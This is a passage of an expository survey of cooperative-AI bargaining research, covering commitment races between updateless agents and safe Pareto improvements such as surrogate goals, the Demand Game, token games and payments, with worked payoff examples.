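It is hard to decide which earlier state of knowledge an updateless agent should use. Kokotajlo explained that if the agent imagines an earlier self that already knows about the threat, that self may give in, in which case being updateless achieves nothing. If the imagined self knows too little, it may choose a policy that the present agent can see is foolish. The agent also can't learn everything first and then choose which facts to ignore, because that choice would depend on those facts.

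Updateless agents can therefore still race. If two of them play Chicken, and each starts out confident that the other will swerve, both may adopt a policy of going straight and keep to it whatever they learn. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, and DiGiovanni treats adopting the theory as a commitment in itself. Kokotajlo had once resolved to be updateless and was later glad that he couldn't bind himself to it, though he admitted he had no clear example of the harm it would have done.

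### A compulsory waiting period

The Boomerang protocol tries to prevent clashes by having agents publish their commitments on a shared system that records the time, such as a blockchain. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed period, and its owner may withdraw it before then.

Suppose Alice and Bob are playing Chicken, and a commitment becomes binding one minute after it is made. One second after the start, Alice commits to going straight. Bob, who hasn't seen this, makes the same commitment a second later. Before their minutes are up, each submits a final decision on whether to withdraw, in a scrambled form that fixes the decision without revealing it. The protocol lets a player make this decision conditional on another player's only if the other's commitment becomes binding first. Bob can therefore write "I withdraw unless Alice withdraws", so that he swerves if she stands firm,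 but Alice can't make her decision conditional on his.

Another rule lets the players improve on a hasty outcome. In one version of the example, Bob loses 20 by swerving into the bushes and Alice gains 10 by going straight. Bob notices that they could both stop, and he could pay Alice 1 and publicly declare her the braver driver. This would leave Alice with 11 and Bob with a loss of 1. Alice can agree to withdraw on condition that Bob keeps this promise, even though his promise becomes binding after her decision does.

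The protocol deliberately leaves one race at the start, so whoever publishes first has the advantage. In the division of 100, the faster agent would tend to get 60 and the slower one 40, which is much better for both than getting nothing. But the slower agent could still refuse to back down, perhaps to build a reputation for ruthlessness. Agents could also make binding commitments elsewhere, or pay a trusted intermediary to vouch for a decision before the waiting period ends. The protocol works only if nearly everyone uses it and credible commitments are difficult to make outside it.

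*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* studies a setting in which no agent can commit alone. Each agent proposes an action for itself, and the joint plan binds only if all agents accept it. If any agent declines, they all act freely. No agent can win by locking in a demand first, but this again requires that agents have no other commitment device, and an agent that can modify its own code may already have one.

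### Committing before looking

The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that agents have no reason to hurry. An agent only has to commit before it simulates its rival closely enough to learn the rival's commitment, and before its own reasoning becomes too complicated for the rival to simulate. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) could think for a very long time without missing either deadline.

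Both sides might still ask for slightly too much, so the post proposes penalties that grow with the size of the overlap. Suppose each side demands 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each side's final share x then satisfies

x = 49 − 0.5(51 − x),

so each keeps 47%. The second penalty is there to deter gambling. Without it, an agent could demand 70% in the hope of meeting a pushover, and would still keep 49% if it met someone firm.

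Under the same rule, two demands for 60 would leave each side with 20 instead of nothing, but this also makes demanding 60 more tempting. In the earlier calculation, committing would now be worthwhile when 60(1 − p) + 20p exceeds 40, so the threshold for p rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Anything that makes clashes less harmful, including safe Pareto improvements, can have this effect unless the agents make the same demands as before.

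Within days, on 13 April, the post's author gave the solution a 75% chance of working, because an agent might accidentally imagine its rival accurately enough for the rival to influence it. On 16 April the author reported a potentially fatal flaw involving rivals that have turned themselves into "rocks with ultimatums", which make a fixed demand and cannot negotiate.

A firm agent could add an exception to its policy and yield to any agent that became a rock without knowing about the exception. This seems harmless, because an exception the rock didn't know about can't have encouraged it to become one. But if many agents reason this way, agents benefit from becoming rocks early and in ignorance, and the race returns. One reply is that agents should refuse the rock's demand in order to punish whoever decided to create it, but this works only if that decision depended on how others would respond.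 The author still thought the graduated penalties could stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

### What follows for decision theory

In later comments, Kokotajlo concluded that commitment races are a fundamental challenge to decision theory. He thought there may be no simple decision rule that does well among many different agents that learn about each other and modify themselves. This included causal, evidential and updateless decision theory, which all tell an agent to maximise expected value but differ in how to calculate it. He suggested that many people might do better among such agents than the best rule of this kind, though he hoped he was wrong.

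He therefore proposed looking at less tidy ways of making decisions. One could, for example, imagine giving a wise person better tools and more time. An agent could also have a nearly absolute rule against letting others exploit it, with a trained classifier to recognise exploitation. Or it could avoid thinking about what hostile agents might do until it had worked out a good way to bargain. Kokotajlo accepted that the rule against exploitation stops others from profiting at the agent's expense but can't protect the agent from a rival already committed to carrying out its threats at a loss.

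Kokotajlo nevertheless became fairly optimistic. Threats are less attractive when many potential victims have defences, because a bully wastes resources on fights. Real agents, unlike the consequentialists in his argument, would probably start with some of these defences from evolution, culture or training. He expected AI systems to handle such conflicts better than people do, but still considered the risk high enough to be one of his main priorities. Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, was less hopeful. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and pointed out that AI systems that learn to bargain from people may be no better at it than people.

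### Formal models and evidence

Economists have good formal models of how commitments clash. In the simplest model in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei 2025), two players divide a surplus once. Each can stay flexible or pay a small cost to commit to a share, and incompatible commitments destroy the surplus. If both stay flexible, they split it according to an existing status quo. In equilibrium, anyone who commits demands everything. Committing to one's status quo share or less is always worse than staying flexible. Once both players know this, any demand between that share and the whole surplus does worse than randomising between demanding everything and staying flexible. In a related model, each attempt to commit succeeds with probability q. Both players try, so they clash with probability q², or 81% of the time if q is 0.9.

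Repeated dealings can make players more moderate. In Pei's model, each agreement becomes the status quo for the next round. Pei proves that in some equilibria, very patient players with tiny commitment costs demand half each in almost every round. Worse equilibria also exist, and the result doesn't apply to two AI systems that lock in their demands once and for all.

How long commitments last also matters. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models bargainers whose commitments expire at random. They begin with incompatible demands and reach agreement only when one side's commitment expires. Faster expiry makes the terms more equal. This is a reason to worry about commitments written into code, which may never expire.

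*Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that, with more than two parties, an inefficient equilibrium always exists if agreement must be unanimous, whereas every equilibrium is efficient under majority rule. This is probably because a majority can leave out a party that demands too much, which isn't possible when only two AI systems are dividing a resource.

None of these models includes an agent that chooses to stop learning so that it can commit sooner, so that part of Kokotajlo's argument still depends on informal reasoning and small examples like the division of 100. No one has documented AI systems racing each other to commit, and few AI agents can yet bind themselves credibly. The nearest evidence will come from tests of whether language models endorse irreversible commitments without considering alternatives, which DiGiovanni's agenda includes. Such tests can show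 that a model is hasty, but a race requires at least two agents that can bind themselves and respond to each other's timing.

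## Safe Pareto improvements for delegated bargaining

Two parties may both want to avoid a fight but find no deal that they both prefer to risking one. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an empty desert with oil. If only one country claims the desert, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither claims it, they get 1 each. If both claim it, they go to war and get −3 each.

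Suppose Aliceland trusts its negotiators and thinks there is a 90% chance that Bobbesia will back down and a 10% chance of war. Its expected payoff is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5. Bobbesia expects the same with the roles reversed. No deal can give both countries 1.5, because their payoffs add up to at most 2.

Yet both would welcome a change that affected only the war. If clashing claims brought each country 1 instead of −3, and the bargaining stayed the same, each would expect 1.9. To welcome the change, they would not have to agree on who is likely to back down, or even assign probabilities. Keeping the bargaining the same is hard, because a milder clash normally makes high demands more tempting. Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) address this by having the negotiators bargain as if a clash were still as bad as war.

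### Surrogate goals

Surrogate goals began as a way to deflect threats. A principal gives its agent an extra goal so that others will threaten that goal instead of something the principal cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Baumann coined the name a year later in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*.

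*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives an example in which an AI agent makes decisions for Bob. Alice tells the agent that unless Bob leaves the local market, she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. Bob can prepare for this by making his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing.

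Suppose the market is worth $200 to Alice and $150 to Bob, the advertisements would cost Alice $100 and Bob $300 in lost business, and Bob's agent gives in 60% of the time. By default, Alice gains 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 100 = $80 on average, while Bob loses 0.6 × 150 + 0.4 × 300 = $210. With the surrogate goal, Alice still gains $80, because threatening to burn $100 works equally often and carrying out the threat costs her the same. Bob's average loss falls to 0.6 × 150 = $90. His agent still gives in 60% of the time, so he may still lose the market.

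Other defences change the balance between the two sides. If Bob's agent refused all threats, Alice would be worse off, and Baumann warns that she might then punish Bob for adopting the policy by harming what he really cares about. Bob could also pay Alice to leave him alone, but he would have to set the amount by estimating what she would otherwise do, whereas a surrogate goal requires no such estimate.

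In this version Alice is indifferent between the two threats, so she may still choose the advertisements. Bob could make his agent give in less often to the original threat, but that would change how the agent treats people who have never heard of surrogate goals. DiGiovanni describes a less disruptive fix, in which the agent gives in to a slightly cheaper surrogate threat as often as to the original. If burning $99 works as well as spending $100 on advertisements, Alice prefers to burn the money. The discount may have to be larger if she doubts that the agent cares about the surrogate goal.

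The surrogate goal must be chosen carefully, because an agent that hates burnt money might waste effort preventing it everywhere. Baumann therefore uses the example of something that hardly ever occurs, a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Alternatively, the goal could become active only when somebody makes a threat, but then the agent must be able to tell threats from ordinary offers of trade. The surrogate goal must also be separate from the original one. If the surrogate goal were preventing murder, for instance, a death threat would target both.

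The threatener must also believe that the agent has the surrogate goal. But an agent that already has the goal has a reason to hide it, so the principal should announce the goal beforehand or build it in from the start. If the threatener takes the announcement for a bluff, the principal faces the same threats as before. Yudkowsky, who had thought of a similar idea independently, objects that an agent that has come to care about platinum spheres has the same reason to protect them with another surrogate goal. Baumann answers that the agent could also care about keeping its present goals.

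The two threats must also be about equally burdensome for the threatener to carry out, which may be the most difficult condition to meet. Making a sphere is legal and killing someone isn't, so the surrogate threat could be much easier to carry out, which would encourage extortion. The cost of platinum also changes over time and differs between threateners. Baumann lists private information as a main obstacle in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) models a threatener who alone knows how burdensome each threat would be, for example because of damage to its reputation. The principal then has to set the exchange rate between the two threats without knowing the right rate.

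### The Demand Game

Oesterheld and Conitzer generalised surrogate goals to SPIs in a 2021 conference paper, and a longer journal version followed in 2022. In their framework, each principal has a delegate play the game. Here the principals are the two countries' parliaments and the delegates are expert commissions. Each parliament trusts its commission to play well but can't predict what it will do.

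The parliaments can see each other's instructions, and each commission must follow its own. By default, a parliament tells its commission to do whatever is best for the country. It can instead forbid some actions, reward the commission according to payoffs that differ from the country's, or both.

In the full Demand Game, each country also decides whether to raise an army. Aliceland chooses the row.

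| | Claim, armed | Yield, armed | Claim, unarmed | Yield, unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim, armed** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Yield, armed** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Claim, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Yield, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

An armed country invades an unarmed one, so both armed actions dominate both unarmed ones. The commissions will therefore arm, which leaves only the four outcomes in the top left. These form a game like Chicken, in which even brilliant commissions may end up at war.

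The SPI has two parts. The parliaments forbid their commissions to arm, and they reward them according to this table:

| | Claim, unarmed | Yield, unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim, unarmed** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Yield, unarmed** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Only the top left entry differs from what the countries actually receive. If two unarmed leaders both claim the desert, they do no damage and each country gets 1. But the commissions lose as much from this clash as they would from a war, so they have the same reasons to avoid it as they had to avoid war. The altered payoffs serve as a surrogate goal for both sides.

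Each parliament must make its instruction conditional on the other's. If Bobbesia disarmed unconditionally, Aliceland could arm and get 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore write the instruction as a program. It has the delegate play the new game if the other country's program is analogous, and otherwise claim the desert with an army. A country that deviates then faces an army, and the most it can get is 0, by yielding. The new game never gives a country less than 0, so neither gains by deviating, and the two programs form a program equilibrium. Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that for any SPI, some program equilibrium implements it, as long as default play gives every principal at least its minimax payoff.

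### The definition and its two assumptions

Let Γ be the original game, with payoffs u to the principals, and let Γˢ be the game that the delegates play under the new instructions. Write Π(Γ) for the outcome the delegates would reach in Γ. The principals don't know what it is. Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if

u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty,

where the inequality must hold for every principal. Both sides use the principals' true payoffs, since the altered ones serve only to steer the delegates. The SPI is strict if at least one principal also has some chance of doing better. DiGiovanni's more general definition allows any such change to the parties' programs, not only a new game for their delegates.

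How can anyone be certain of this inequality without knowing either outcome? It is enough to know how the two outcomes are related. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a relation an outcome correspondence. Let Φ be a rule that assigns to each outcome of Γ a set of outcomes of another game Γ′. They write

Γ ~Φ Γ′ if Π(Γ′) ∈ Φ(Π(Γ)) with certainty.

In words, if the delegates would reach outcome a in the first game, they would reach one of the outcomes in Φ(a) in the second. They prove that Γˢ is an SPI on Γ exactly when some outcome correspondence between the two always leads to outcomes at least as good for every principal. The proof is short, and the theorem doesn't supply any correspondences. Those have to come from assumptions about the delegates, and Oesterheld and Conitzer make two:

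1. **Dominated actions.** The delegates never play a strictly dominated action, and removing it from the game doesn't change what they do.
2. **Isomorphic games.** If two games have no dominated actions and the same structure, the delegates play them alike. Two games have the same structure if one can match up their actions so that uᵢ(a) = λᵢu′ᵢ(Φ(a)) + cᵢ for every player i and outcome a, with λᵢ positive. Each player's payoffs may thus differ in scale and starting point, but not in any way that matters to the choice.

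In the Demand Game, the first assumption removes the unarmed actions. The remaining armed game has the same payoffs as the commissions' reward table, so by the second assumption the commissions would both claim the desert without armies if and only if they would have gone to war. A clash worth 1 to each side therefore replaces a war worth −3 to each, and the other three outcomes keep their values. The SPI is strict if war had any chance of happening.

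The assumptions are weaker than assuming that the delegates play an equilibrium, but they aren't trivial. The first assumption fails if the delegates can make commitments themselves or read each other's programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, such delegates might cooperate even though cooperation is dominated.

The second assumption has a technical difficulty with games like Rock–Paper–Scissors, which can be matched with itself by turning rock into paper, paper into scissors and scissors into rock. If the delegates had to respect every matching, they would have to play paper whenever they play rock. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore assume that play respects only one of the matchings. Which one it respects doesn't matter for finding SPIs, because if one matching improves every outcome, they all do. To show that the assumptions are consistent, they imagine that each delegate has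 a book with one page for each game structure, looks up the game it faces, and plays the strategy listed there. The delegates' books cover the same games but may list different strategies.

A deeper objection comes from Schelling's focal points, the options that stand out because of their names or history. People may treat an army on the border differently from a delegation at a summit, even when the payoffs match. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that relevant context should count as part of the game, and that the assumption then applies only if the context carries over too. This reply preserves the assumption but limits its use, since few real disputes consist only of payoffs. Experiments can test whether language models respond the same way to original and surrogate threats.

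### When safe improvements exist

The SPI depends on the unarmed actions. In the Chicken game introduced at the start, no action is dominated, so the delegates might reach any of the four outcomes. New instructions can then only rearrange these outcomes, so replacing one with a better one would mean replacing another with a worse one. The two assumptions therefore can't yield a strict SPI unless the game contains outcomes that the delegates would otherwise never reach.

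Principals can avoid this limit if they can attach new consequences to the delegates' announced moves, as in the token games that Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider. A strict SPI then exists whenever the delegates might reach an inefficient outcome, and an algorithm can find it quickly. The method may not suit two actual drivers, because their friends admire them for accepting a grave risk.

Principals who are willing to rely on probabilities can sometimes do better than any SPI. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a game in which the delegates always end up at either (4, 0) or (0, 4), although the principals could order an outcome worth (3, 3). If the two results are equally likely, each principal averages 2 and would prefer 3. But no SPI can replace the default outcomes with (3, 3), because both are efficient and changing either would harm one of the principals.

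### Instructions from one side only

Sometimes only one principal needs to give unusual instructions. Suppose two owners each deploy a robot to work on project 1 or project 2. Both owners do better if the robots choose the same project, but the owners disagree about which. The robots also share a resource that the second robot manages. Whatever the second robot does, the first does better by stealing from the resource, so the second guards it tightly, which slows both robots down.

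The first owner can forbid stealing. Guarding is then pointless, so the second robot allows free access without any special instructions. But the first robot might now choose projects differently because its payoffs have changed, so its owner tells it to value the four new outcomes exactly as it would have valued the old ones.

| Projects chosen (first robot, second robot) | Stealing and guarding | No stealing, free access | Value the first robot is told to use |
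|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 | 2 |
| 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 2 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 | 4 |

The second owner's payoffs need no adjustment, since each is 1 higher than before. The two assumptions imply that the robots choose projects as they would have by default, and both owners gain in every row.

An owner with the power to commit need not settle for an SPI. The first owner could order the robot to work on project 2 without stealing. The second robot's best reply is to join it there, which gives the first owner 5, the highest payoff in the table. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that this is often the better move, but they argue that the other side may already be committed to resisting such tactics, as people with a strong sense of fairness seem to be, or may want a reputation for resisting coercion. An SPI gives the other side less reason to resist, because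 it leaves them no worse off than before.

### Finding one, and agreeing on which one

To find an SPI from the two assumptions, one first removes the dominated actions, which is quick, and then matches the remaining actions to actions in the full game so that every outcome becomes at least as good for everyone. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a suitable matching exists is NP-complete, even with two players and even for one-sided SPIs, so no efficient method is likely to work for every game. The difficulty comes from the number of actions that survive the removal, since the running time grows roughly as m to the power l, where m is the total number of actions and l is the number that survive. In the Demand Game, four of the eight actions survive, so a computer can easily check every matching.

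A game may also have several SPIs that favour different parties. Suppose each country's leader has another way of claiming the desert without an army, and if both leaders use it, Aliceland annexes the desert peacefully. The parliaments could then replace war with either the harmless clash, worth 1 to each, or the annexation. Aliceland prefers the annexation, while Bobbesia prefers the clash. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. In other cases a principal may not know which SPI to prefer, because the choice depends on probabilities that the principals hoped not to need.

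Disagreement over which SPI to use can bring back the danger of war. Under the program described earlier, a country sends an army to claim the desert if the other country's program isn't analogous to its own. If Aliceland's program requires one SPI and Bobbesia's requires the other, both send their armies, and war is certain rather than just possible. Programs that fall back on default delegation would be safer, because the countries would then lose only the improvement if their programs didn't match.

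Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a principal can be compliant and accept whichever SPI the other side demands, unless a further SPI would improve on it. Even if Bobbesia accepts Aliceland's favourite, it gets 0 instead of the −3 it would have had. They also suggest that a symmetric SPI may be a natural choice in a symmetric game. Compliance is good advice for a party that mainly fears war, but it invites the other side to demand the SPI most favourable to itself, and two compliant parties still need some rule for choosing. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) examines whether rational parties would prefer an SPI to their other options at all.

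### Comparing games without choosing an equilibrium

The reasoning behind SPIs also applies without delegation. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) consider a principal who chooses which game a group of agents will play. The principal may care about all the agents, one of them, or only its own interests. The choice usually depends on how the agents would play. For example, it is hard to say whether two friends would do better in Chicken or in a game that just pays them $5 each.

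Some games can still be compared. Suppose a second game has the same structure as the armed part of the Demand Game, but each payoff x becomes 2x + 4. War then gives −2 each instead of −3, and a successful claim gives 8 instead of 2. War in the second game is still worse than peace in the first, so the second game could turn out worse if the agents play the two games differently. But if they play both the same way, every outcome is replaced by a better one. The second game is then a safe Pareto improvement, even if nobody knows whether the agents would fight.

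Longer arguments combine several assumptions. The 2025 paper treats each game as an unknown whose value is the outcome the agents would reach. Each assumption is a list of the pairs of outcomes that two games could jointly have. Most of the reasoning uses three rules, which let one chain a list linking games 1 and 2 with a list linking games 2 and 3, keep only the pairs that appear on both of two lists for the same games, and reverse the order of the games in a list.

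This example uses payoffs from the paper. The numbers before each arrow are for the first game, and those after it are for the second.

| | Column plays high | Column plays low |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays high** | 8, 8 → 9, 8 | 0, 4 → 1, 3 |
| **Row plays low** | 4, 0 → 4, 1 | 7, 7 → 7, 7 |

High has the largest possible payoff, but low is safer. None of the changes makes high less attractive or low more attractive to the player choosing it. So a player who would play high in the first game would plausibly also play high in the second, while one who would play low might switch. This isn't enough for a safe improvement, because if both would play low in the first game and only Row switched in the second, they would get 1 and 3 instead of 7 each.

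If we also assume that the players reach an equilibrium without randomising, they both play high or both play low. If both would play high in the first game, the second game changes their payoffs from 8 each to 9 and 8. If both would play low, they either stay at 7 each or move up to 9 and 8. The second game is therefore a safe improvement whichever equilibrium they reach. Oesterheld and Conitzer find the added assumption questionable in games with several equilibria, so this conclusion is weaker than the one about the Demand Game.

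In general, the rules don't find every improvement that follows from the assumptions. Confirming an improvement requires ruling out every combination of outcomes that fits all the lists but makes the second game worse. This problem is co-NP-complete, so an efficient method that always works is unlikely to exist.

The rules do yield everything that follows from the assumptions if the assumptions are max-closed. An assumption is max-closed if the outcomes of each game can be ranked so that whenever a list allows the pairs (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), it also allows the pair made of the higher-ranked x and the higher-ranked y. The ranking needn't reflect anyone's preferences. The two assumptions from the earlier work are max-closed, and so are the two used in the high–low example. For any finite set of games, a computer can therefore find in polynomial time all the safe improvements that follow from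 these assumptions.

This is consistent with the earlier result that finding an SPI is NP-complete. In the delegation setting, the principals can choose among infinitely many payoff tables for their delegates, and the hard part is searching through the possible instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that any improvement implied by infinitely many games and assumptions follows from finitely many of them. So in the delegation setting too, the rules can derive every improvement that follows from the two assumptions, and the search remains hard even for a principal who can use any valid argument from them.

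## Safe Pareto improvements through promises that can be checked

The SPI for the Demand Game requires each parliament to believe that the other's commission fears a harmless clash as much as a war. Watching the commissions wouldn't confirm this. Suppose Aliceland secretly rewards its commission according to the country's true payoffs. Between unarmed countries, claiming then brings 2 instead of 1 if Bobbesia yields, and 1 instead of 0 if Bobbesia also claims, so Aliceland's commission always claims. Bobbesia's commission still counts a clash as −3, so it yields if it expects Aliceland to claim. Aliceland gets the desert, and an observer sees only that one side claimed and the other yielded, which could also have happened if both had been honest.

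Bobbesia would have to inspect the other commission's reasoning to catch the cheat. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, accept that this is sometimes possible, but think it is infeasible when people or groups of people make the decisions. So they use only promises that are ex post verifiable, meaning that anyone who observes the game can tell whether a player broke them. A court could enforce such a promise as a contract, or a breach could damage the player's reputation. The players also don't need delegates, because nobody's goals have to change. The approach still needs the two assumptions about dominated actions and games with the same structure.

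### Giving up actions

The simplest promise of this sort is disarmament, a commitment not to take certain actions. In one example, Alice and Bob are negotiating a contract, and each makes a low, medium or high demand. Alice is a lawyer and can hide loopholes in the fine print, which always benefits her. Bob therefore insists on a simple contract, which limits the damage but makes the deal less valuable. If Alice promises their friends that she will leave the loopholes out, and she would lose more by breaking this promise than she would gain from the loopholes, Bob can accept a more flexible contract. The table gives the payoffs before and after her promise, with Alice's first.

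| | Bob demands low | Bob demands medium | Bob demands high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice demands low** | 3, 3 → 4, 4 | 3, 4 → 4, 5 | 2, 6 → 3, 7 |
| **Alice demands medium** | 4, 3 → 5, 4 | 4, 4 → 5, 5 | 1, 1 → 2, 2 |
| **Alice demands high** | 6, 2 → 7, 3 | 1, 1 → 2, 2 | 1, 1 → 2, 2 |

Every payoff rises by 1, so the structure is unchanged and both should make the same demands as before. The example has a small gap, because with the published payoffs Bob is indifferent between simple and flexible contracts once the loopholes are gone. The argument works only if choosing a simple contract also lowers his payoff slightly.

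Disarmament alone would not have worked for the two robots that share a resource, because the first robot's owner also had to change that robot's goals. With disarmament alone, the remaining game has to match the old one without any change to the robots' goals.

This makes suitable disarmaments hard to find. Even checking a proposed one is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are identical apart from their labels. No known method solves that problem in polynomial time, though it is probably easier than the NP-complete problems. Deciding whether a game has any disarmament SPI is NP-complete, even if only one of two players disarms. That player may have to give up more than the tempting actions before the rest of the game matches the original.

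### Token games

Players have more freedom if they first promise to act on the result of a token game, in which they only announce moves. Suppose melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. Each can claim either the disputed part or the full seaway, including the other's waters, by announcement or by sending its navy. If only one country claims the other's waters, international outrage results in a payoff of −10 for that country and 10 for the other. Claiming the full seaway is therefore dominated, and by default both countries claim only the disputed part. The table gives their payoffs from claiming the disputed part, followed by the payoffs of the token game.

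| | Column announces | Column sends navy |
|---|---|---|
| **Row announces** | 2, 2 → 3.2, 3.2 | 0, 5 → 2, 5 |
| **Row sends navy** | 5, 0 → 5, 2 | −10, −10 → −4, −4 |

If each country expects to get 5, they can't agree on a single outcome, because no outcome gives them more than 7 in total. But both can accept the token game, which changes each payoff v to 0.6v + 2. This preserves the game's structure and never makes either country worse off.

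The countries produce the new payoffs by using outcomes they would otherwise never reach. If both claim the full seaway and only one sends its navy, that country gets 8 and the other gets −1. To produce (5, 2), they hold a public lottery that gives the 8 to Row with probability 2/3 and to Column with probability 1/3. After a token clash, they flip a fair coin to decide whether both announce claims to the disputed part or both send their navies there, for an average payoff of −4 each.

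An observer can check every step. The countries write their moves on paper and reveal them together, or use cryptography to fix their moves before revealing them. For the lottery, they can each submit a string of random bits and combine the two strings. However, in an earlier version of the paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) note that a lottery delivers the token payoffs only on average. For example, Row has a one in three chance of ending up with −1 even after winning the token game.

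When does such a token game exist? To preserve the structure, each player's payoffs must change by a rule of the form mv + b, with m positive. An efficient outcome has to keep its payoffs, because raising one player's would lower the other's. In a two-player game, this gives three cases:

- If default play can't reach any efficient outcome, an SPI always exists.
- If it can reach efficient outcomes with two or more different pairs of payoffs, no SPI of this form exists. Each player's rule would have to leave two different payoffs unchanged, and the only straight line that does so leaves everything unchanged.
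- If it can reach only one efficient pair of payoffs, the answer depends on where that pair lies. A player for whom it is neither the best nor the worst possibility can't gain, because any change of slope would lower that player's payoffs on one side of it. An SPI exists if the pair is the best or worst possibility for both players, and doesn't if it is so for neither. If it is so for only one player, the game must also allow that player's other payoffs to rise while the opponent's stay the same.

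A computer can decide the question in polynomial time for any number of players. If each token result must stand for a single outcome rather than a lottery, this is still true when the number of players is fixed.

### Acting on what one would have done

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider players who can prove what they would have done by default. Such a player can promise to take one action whenever they would otherwise have taken another. For example, the first robot's owner could promise that the robot will work on whichever project it would have chosen as a thief, but without stealing.

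If every player can do this, an SPI exists whenever default play might end in an inefficient outcome, because the players can replace that outcome with a better one. In Chicken, they would both swerve whenever they would otherwise have crashed. If only one player can do it, the others still choose for themselves, and deciding whether an SPI exists is NP-hard. But few players can prove what they would have done. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's examples of players who can are people known to be copying a public figure's strategy or following the advice of a forthcoming paper.

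### Chicken with Concede

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, later gave players in token games three more powers. Players may burn utility (deliberately make themselves worse off), pay each other, or sell a contract to an outside party. Their first example is a game of Chicken in which Column can also concede.

| | Column dares | Column swerves | Column concedes |
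|---|---|---|---|
| **Row dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Row swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Column always does better by swerving than by conceding, so by default Column never concedes, which leaves ordinary Chicken. The token game replaces each remaining payoff v with 0.5v + 2.5, so −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4, and 5 stays the same.

| | Column announces "dare" | Column announces "swerve" |
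|---|---|---|
| **Row announces "dare"** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **Row announces "swerve"** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Suppose Row announces "dare" and Column announces "swerve". Row then dares and Column concedes, which gives them 8 and 0, and Row pays Column 3. They end up with 5 and 3 instead of the default 5 and 1. If both announce "swerve", Column concedes and Row pays 4, and if only Column announces "dare", Row pays 5. If both announce "dare", they hold a lottery in which they crash with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise, which gives each −2 on average.

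### Why burning utility can help

Destroying value can make an improvement possible, though this seems odd. Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate this with a larger game called Hawk-Dove-Crazy, but the same thing happens in Chicken with Concede if the players can't pay each other.

The only efficient outcome that default play can reach is (1, 5). A payoff of 1 is neither the best nor the worst Row can get, so Row's payoffs can't change. Column's can rise, but only if the crash is replaced by an outcome worth exactly −9 to Row and more than −9 to Column. No combination of moves does this, because Row gets −9 only in a crash, which also gives Column −9. So without burning or payments, no token game is an SPI.

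With burning, Column's payoffs can follow the rule 0.75v + 1.25. After a token clash, both players swerve and get 3 each. Row then burns 12 and Column burns 8.5, leaving them with −9 and −5.5. The other outcomes need little or no burning. For example, if Column concedes with probability 0.6 and the players otherwise choose the outcome worth (1, 5), Row averages 5.2 and Column averages 2. Row then burns 0.2, so the payoffs are (5, 2) instead of (5, 1).

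In two-player games, burning makes a structure-preserving SPI possible in exactly two cases. In the first, default play can't reach any efficient outcome. In the second, it can reach only one efficient pair of payoffs, and that pair gives at least one player the best payoff they could get, when they could also get less. If ordinary token games offer no SPI, burning can benefit only one player, here Column.

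### Payments and outside contracts

With payments, only the total payoff matters, because the players can divide it as they like. If default play never reaches the highest possible total, an SPI exists. In Chicken with Concede, default play produces a total of at most 6, but conceding produces 8.

If default play can reach the highest total payoff, every outcome with that total must keep its payoffs. An SPI then exists only if some player gets the same payoff in all of those outcomes, that payoff is the best or worst the player can get under default play, and the player could also get a different one. Suppose Column can't concede, and Row gets 6 instead of 5 for daring while Column swerves. That outcome is now the only one with the highest total, 7, and it gives Row its highest payoff. An SPI can therefore change each of Row's payoffs v to 0.8v + 1.2, which keeps the 6 and raises the rest,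 while Column's payoffs stay the same. For example, (1, 5) becomes (2, 5), which the players produce by having Row dare, Column swerve, and Row pay Column 4. No action in this game is dominated, so most earlier methods could do no better than having the players agree on a single outcome.

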